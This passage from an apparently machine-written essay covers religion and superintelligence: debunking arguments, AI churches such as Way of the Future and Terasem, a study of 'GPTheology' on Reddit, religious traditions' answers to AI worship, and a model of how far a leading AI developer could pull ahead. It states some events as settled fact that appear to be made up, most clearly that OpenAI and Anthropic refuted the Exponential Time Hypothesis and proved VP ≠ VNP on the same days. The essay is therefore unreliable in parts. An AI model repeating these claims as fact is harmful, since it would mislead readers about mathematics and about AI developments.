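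The reply is correct that a belief's origin does not determine whether it is true, but it leaves out that the origin can affect whether the belief is justified. Someone who learns that a forecast of rain came from a coin toss no longer has a reason to believe it, although it may still rain. Step 2 would likewise undermine a belief in superintelligence supported only by inherited hope, but it does not affect an argument with independent evidence. For example, the estimate of how many copies a company could run uses figures for computing power that anyone can check, whatever the author's religious beliefs.

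Resemblance to religion can still be weak evidence that a predicted breakthrough is imaginary. Suppose people describe nine in ten imaginary breakthroughs in religious language, and six in ten real ones. By Bayes' theorem, someone who thought a breakthrough 50 per cent likely to be real should lower that to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent, on hearing such language. If people use it equally often in both cases, the figure should not change. People do use religious language about real inventions. J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the first successful nuclear test the name Trinity, and later said it had brought to mind a line of Hindu scripture.

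Reed and Singler disagree about how to apply this to AI. Reed accepts that culture explains why people imagine a god-like machine, but adds that such a machine might one day exist and be dangerous. Singler replies that he overlooks how much the scenarios come from an apocalyptic culture. She is probably right about their origin, but that doesn't refute Reed's point, because a culture could produce a scenario that later came true.

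In a more careful version of the debunking argument, the conclusion is only that beliefs shaped by hope or fear need extra checking. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that implicit religious stories may distort estimates of risk, and that these stories led the philosopher Toby Ord to overemphasise AI compared with climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for climate change. To show that religion distorted these numbers, a critic would have to find the step in Ord's reasoning where he lacks evidence and relies on a religious story instead.

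In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for one such distortion. If forecasters hoped that AI would save them from death, they should tend to predict that it would arrive shortly before the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern in 95 predictions of human-level AI. They did find that forecasters often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but hope of immortality does not seem to explain this tendency. Sceptics' views should get extra checking too, since people can reject a risk because it frightens them or because they don't want to sound like a preacher.

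Dembski criticizes reverence for AGI as idolatry. He describes an idol as a lesser thing that people revere at the expense of a greater one. He argues that people are greater than any technology they make, so revering AGI degrades them and ultimately God. He compares AGI's builders to the woodcutter in the Book of Isaiah, who burns half a log to cook his dinner and carves the other half into a god. Dembski also believes that AGI is impossible because the mind is not a machine, but he argues for that separately.

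The charge of idolatry could be fair even if superintelligence is possible. Dembski cites Saint Paul, who calls covetousness a form of idolatry, and the things people covet exist. But someone can think a superintelligence would be extremely powerful without thinking it deserves worship. Mitchell Howe made this point in 2002 about the "Sysop", an imagined AI that would run the world the way an operator runs a computer. In a reply that Singler quotes, he told people who called the Sysop a god that it would want no worship, could not claim to have created the universe and would take orders from mortals.

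Rationalists, as LessWrong's members often call themselves, add that their claims, unlike religious ones, make predictions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that a belief should determine what people expect to observe. Kurzweil made a similar defence in 2008, saying that the singularity "did not start from religion" but from more than 30 years of research on trends in technology (Press and Appearances, *Ray Kurzweil*, 2008). The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that nobody could ever confirm or disprove Kurzweil's story of a universe that fulfils its purpose by filling itself with mind.

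Bess is right about cosmic purpose, but many of Kurzweil's other claims are easy to test. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, which did not happen. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the computer from a person.

Prophecies can make testable predictions too. The American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ would return in 1844, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October. The difference between science and prophecy lies in whether the method behind a prediction has worked before and whether its supporters lower their confidence when it fails. Extrapolating trends in computing power has worked fairly well for several decades, but no trend measured so far is much help in predicting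 when people will upload their minds or the universe will wake up.

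## AI worship and the answers of religious traditions

Most people who use religious language about AI do not worship it, but a few have founded organisations that do. Thinkers in the older religions mostly reject such worship. Some of their objections depend on what machines cannot do and would weaken if a superintelligence had god-like power, while others would apply however powerful the machine became.

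### Way of the Future

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Solon (2017) was among the journalists who reported this two years later. In California filings, Levandowski stated the church's mission as "to develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence", and to improve society through worship of this Godhead. Gizmodo reports that US tax documents listed him as the church's "Dean" and chief executive. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) adds that the Dean could appoint the board and was writing a scripture, "The Manual". Futurism reports that he also planned public ceremonies.

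Levandowski thought people would have no better word than "god" for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. The MIT Press Reader quotes his explanation that it would be "not a god in the sense that it makes lightning or causes hurricanes". He also did not claim that it already existed or had created the world. It would therefore have god-like power only in the relative sense.

Anthony Levandowski called the machine's rise to power the "Transition". A forum thread, *Ex-Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, quotes the church website's description of a "peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet". Levandowski asked whether people would rather be the machine's pets or its livestock. In The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously*, he hopes the machine will see people as "its beloved elders" and let them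 keep some rights.

The plan assumes that a machine would respond to respect with kindness, as many people do, but it would do so only if its training had given it a similar tendency. Research on how to give machines good goals would address this more directly than worship. The church intended to fund projects on benevolent AI, according to 24sata's *Želite li biti kućni ljubimac ili stoka?*, but its tax filings showed just over $175,000. That money went to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, when the church closed in 2021. In 2023 Levandowski announced that he was reviving the project and said a few thousand people were interested, a number nobody has independently confirmed.

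### Terasem

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt and her wife, Bina, founded the Terasem movement in 2004. It teaches that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential. Members can keep their existing religion. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* calls Levandowski the first person to promote AI as God and register a church for it, but Terasem, which has a similar belief, came earlier.

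Terasem teaches that God is still unfinished, and that people are making God by building technology that knows more, reaches further, can do more and does more good. This gives Terasem an easy answer to why God permits evil, since an unfinished God may not yet be able to prevent it. But if the laws of physics limit all technology, even the finished God would not be omnipotent in the absolute sense.

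The Terasem movement also encourages people to store "mindfiles", collections of videos, writing and personal facts from which future software might recreate them. Like a language model trained on someone's diary, this software could not recover memories that left no trace in its data. Terasem's hope of immortality therefore depends on a fairly loose standard for what counts as the same person.

### Chatbots as oracles

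Far more people use chatbots than have joined either group, and some users describe the answers as guidance from a higher power. Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, call this "GPTheology". They studied it on the discussion site Reddit:

1. They chose six forums, on subjects from futurism to Christianity, and searched for phrases such as "AI god", "digital immortality" and "pray to AI".
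2. They collected the top-ranked posts and up to ten comments on each. After cleaning, they had 2,051 texts.
3. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements from the texts.
4. A program repeatedly merged similar statements, which produced 29 trees, each with a general theme at its root. The researchers then matched the main themes with parts of a religion, such as miracles, prophets and rituals.

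They compare prompts to prayers, carefully worded prompts to rituals, and the hidden workings of a model to the mysteries of faith. Some users fed a chatbot old conversations with dead relatives and described talking to the result as "a blessing". Another user joked about staying polite so that AI would spare them in the coming revolution.

The study shows that such ideas exist, but not how common they are. Its search terms included "worship AI", which selects for people discussing the worship of AI. The terms for ritual also included "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice", which someone could write without any religious feeling. Cheres and colleagues then used the language model to look for religious points in every text, including jokes and criticism. They describe a rising "sect", but they counted no members and measured no change over time. A survey of randomly chosen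 chatbot users would be better evidence of how common these ideas are.

### Catholic teaching

The Roman Catholic Church has given the most detailed official answer. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, describes putting "an artifact of human making" in God's place as idolatry. The note adds that AI may tempt people more than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak or at least seems to.

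The Vatican answers AI worship by calling AI a "pale reflection of humanity", because people design it, train it on human material and keep it running. It argues that someone who worships AI is really worshipping humanity, which then "becomes enslaved to its own work". That description fits today's chatbots well but might not fit a superintelligence. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying human games, and a machine that learned mostly from its own experiments would reflect people even less. The charge of idolatry would still apply, though, because people would have made the machine.

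The note also says the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but describes misuse by malicious people as a more immediate concern.

Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter that sets out Church teaching. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and criticises transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. In his view, the authentic way to become "more than human" is through God's grace. According to the Vatican, he signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on workers' rights.

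Leo begins with the Tower of Babel, which people in the Book of Genesis build to reach heaven. The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God* quotes his warning against a "Babel syndrome", which he links to the "idolatry of profit". The idol in this passage is money, not AI, so his criticism applies to companies that sell AI today, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

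### The Protestant argument from dependence

Many Protestants share a more basic argument with Catholics:

1. God depends on nothing, and everything else depends on God.
2. A superintelligence would begin to exist when people built it, and it would need matter and energy to keep running.
3. So a superintelligence would not be God.

The Westminster Confession, which English and Scottish Protestants wrote in the 1640s, teaches that God has all life in himself and needs nothing from his creatures. A superintelligence would not fit this description, however powerful it became. It could spread to other stars and outlive the Sun, but it would still have had a beginning and would still depend on physical laws it had not made.

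One difficulty is that Christians worship Jesus, who was born at a particular time and needed food. They traditionally answer that his human nature had a beginning but he himself did not. The Nicene Creed, which most churches accept, calls him "begotten, not made", which designers could not say of a machine they had built.

Levandowski could accept the whole argument, since he never claimed that his god was the creator. To show that he should not worship this god, Christians also need the premise that only the creator deserves worship. They find that premise in the Ten Commandments, but someone from a tradition with many limited gods would have no reason to accept it.

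A weaker objection to AI worship depends on the machine's personality. A Christian columnist wrote in VentureBeat in 2017 that an AI god would be "cold and impersonal" and incapable of love. But many users now find chatbots warm, and nobody knows whether a future machine could have feelings.

Martin Luther taught in his Large Catechism of 1529 that whatever people set their hearts on and trust is really their god. By this definition a chatbot can be someone's god without being intelligent at all, so the danger of idolatry doesn't depend on how far AI progresses. In a 2019 statement organised by the Southern Baptists, American evangelical leaders said they expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but denied that it could ever take God's place as the creator of life.

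### Mormon transhumanism

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, welcomes the parallel between God and a superintelligence. Mormon scripture teaches that God has a body, and Joseph Smith, who founded the religion, preached in 1844 that God had once been a man. Mormons who accept this teaching reject the idea that God must differ completely from anything that develops over time. In *Religion and Superintelligence*, Cannon (2015) writes that God may be described as "superintelligent posthumanity".

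Cannon hopes that people will themselves evolve into compassionate superintelligence, with machines or by merging with them. He connects this hope to theosis, the Christian belief that people can come to share in God's nature. He doesn't think success is inevitable, and he warns that a religious superintelligence could be "sublimely compassionate or horribly oppressive".

His "New God Argument" adds a claim about the past. If humanity's descendants become superintelligent and create many worlds like this one, most such worlds will have been created, so this one probably was too. With one original world and 999 created ones, the chance of living in the original would be one in a thousand. Someone who trusts that humanity has such a future should therefore also trust that superhuman beings made the present world. The argument works only if those beings can create worlds with conscious inhabitants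 and choose to do so. It also doesn't explain who made the first world, which the Protestant conception of God is supposed to explain.

The association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon church, so its views are not official teaching.

### Christ and Antichrist

Cannon also reports that some religious transhumanists find superintelligence in the Bible, connecting the friendly kind with the return of Christ and the unfriendly kind with the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before the end of the world. He admits that people often see what they want to see in religious writings. In one of the Christian discussions that Cheres and colleagues collected, a user suggested that joining human brains to AI could create the Antichrist and a cashless society.

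The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, places the danger among the people who want to restrain AI. He has lectured on the Antichrist for several years, mostly in private. As Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) explains, he means a force that imposes a single world government and holds back technology. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

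1. Nuclear weapons, AI and other technologies make people afraid of catastrophe.
2. Frightened people will accept a world government that promises peace and safety.
3. To keep that promise, the government must control research everywhere.
4. Nobody could escape or overthrow such a government, so it would become a permanent tyranny.

In a letter to the Thessalonians, Saint Paul warns that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety", and Thiel often cites the phrase. The political worry doesn't depend on the Bible, and Bostrom has also warned that a pause in AI development could become permanent. But steps 2 and 4 are much less certain than step 1. Countries have limited nuclear weapons through treaties for more than fifty years without forming a world government. In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat raised another objection with Thiel, that the Antichrist would find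 the surveillance and military technology Thiel invests in very useful.

In leaked recordings of lectures in Nashville in September 2026, Thiel claimed that Leo had written his encyclical to gain popularity and to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. Even if true, this would not refute Leo's arguments. The claim also fits the dates poorly, since the Vatican had published *Antiqua et nova* more than three months before Leo became pope.

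### Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism

These religions have no central authority like the Vatican. Some of their leaders have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which began as a Catholic initiative in 2020. It covers principles such as transparency and fairness but does not address whether a machine could be a god. Older texts are more relevant to that question.

Maimonides, the most influential Jewish philosopher of the Middle Ages, believed that superhuman intelligences already existed. In the *Mishneh Torah*, his twelfth-century code of Jewish law, he wrote that the stars and heavenly spheres are alive and know more than people do, but he forbade worshipping them. In his account, idolatry began when people honoured the stars as God's servants, and their descendants later forgot God. His astronomy was wrong, but his conclusion about worship did not depend on the stars being weak or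 unintelligent.

The Quran contains two kinds of argument against worshipping anything other than God. One is that the golden calf the Israelites worshipped could neither speak to them nor guide them. A chatbot can do both, so this argument would not work against it. In another passage, Abraham considers worshipping a star, then the Moon and then the Sun, but rejects each one when it sets and turns instead to the creator of the heavens and the Earth. That argument would apply to any machine that could break down or lose power, however wise its advice.

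Many Hindus worship carved images after a priest has performed a rite inviting a god to be present. They honour the god, not the statue's cleverness, so it would make no difference if the statue were intelligent. At festivals such as Vishwakarma Puja, workers also honour their tools, and some include their computers. Reverence for a machine in this setting implies nothing about whether it will surpass people.

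Buddhist texts describe gods who are powerful and long-lived but eventually die. In the *Kevaddha Sutta*, a monk asks the gods where the physical elements finally cease. Great Brahma, the highest of them, answers only that he is the all-seeing creator. He then takes the monk aside and admits that he doesn't know but didn't want to say so in front of the other gods, who think he knows everything. A superintelligence could be a god in this limited sense and still have nothing to teach about ending suffering.

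### One God or many

Annalee Newitz, an American science writer, argued in *New Scientist* in November 2026 that the idea of superintelligence copies a Christian picture of the world. Donald Trump had recently ordered the US government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to 72news.ru, Newitz compares the concept, which Bostrom popularised, to an almighty God who rules through a class of priests, and compares people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up to sects that disagree about God's intentions. Newitz thinks such images pass from religion and science fiction into policy.

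The Chinese science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan told Newitz that Chinese tradition has no single almighty God, and that its gods are more like powerful neighbours with official duties. He thinks Chinese people therefore tend to imagine AI as a tool, an official, an assistant or a member of the family. He says their deepest fear is that China will be late for another industrial revolution, whereas Americans ask whether AI will save or condemn them.

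Cheres and colleagues mention a recent example that fits his description: a temple in Malaysia where worshippers can talk to an AI version of Mazu, a Chinese goddess who protects sailors. Language may also have some influence. Urbanomic's *Machine Decision Is Not Final* points out that the Chinese term for AI, *rengong zhineng*, means "humanmade intelligence" and does not suggest something alien.

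This contrast is oversimplified. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes a Chinese collection called *Artificial Gods*, in which AI is sometimes a powerful destroyer. Big Think warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business and national interests. Some people in China also fear a single dominant AI. In a September 2026 post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expresses a political rather than religious fear, asking what society would become if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI for ever.

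Monotheism may explain why many Western writers find one all-powerful machine easy to imagine, but there is also an argument for it that uses no religion. It starts from how quickly AI systems might improve one another. Suppose two developers follow the same growth curve, and the second is a time τ behind. If growth is exponential at a rate k, the leader's advantage is always a factor of e^(kτ). With a doubling every six months and a lag of six months, the leader is always exactly twice as far ahead. If growth is hyperbolic and the leader's curve would become infinite after a further time s, the advantage is

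1 + τ/s

With the same six-month lag, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rivals a year before that date and 27 times as capable a week before it. A small lead could therefore let one machine dominate all the others, whatever the country's religion. If growth slows first, as Genewein and colleagues expect, the rivals can catch up.

So far the leading developers have stayed close in capability. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and later also announced their claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day. If they remain this close, there may be several very powerful machines with different owners and purposes, which would be more like Chen's neighbours than one almighty God.
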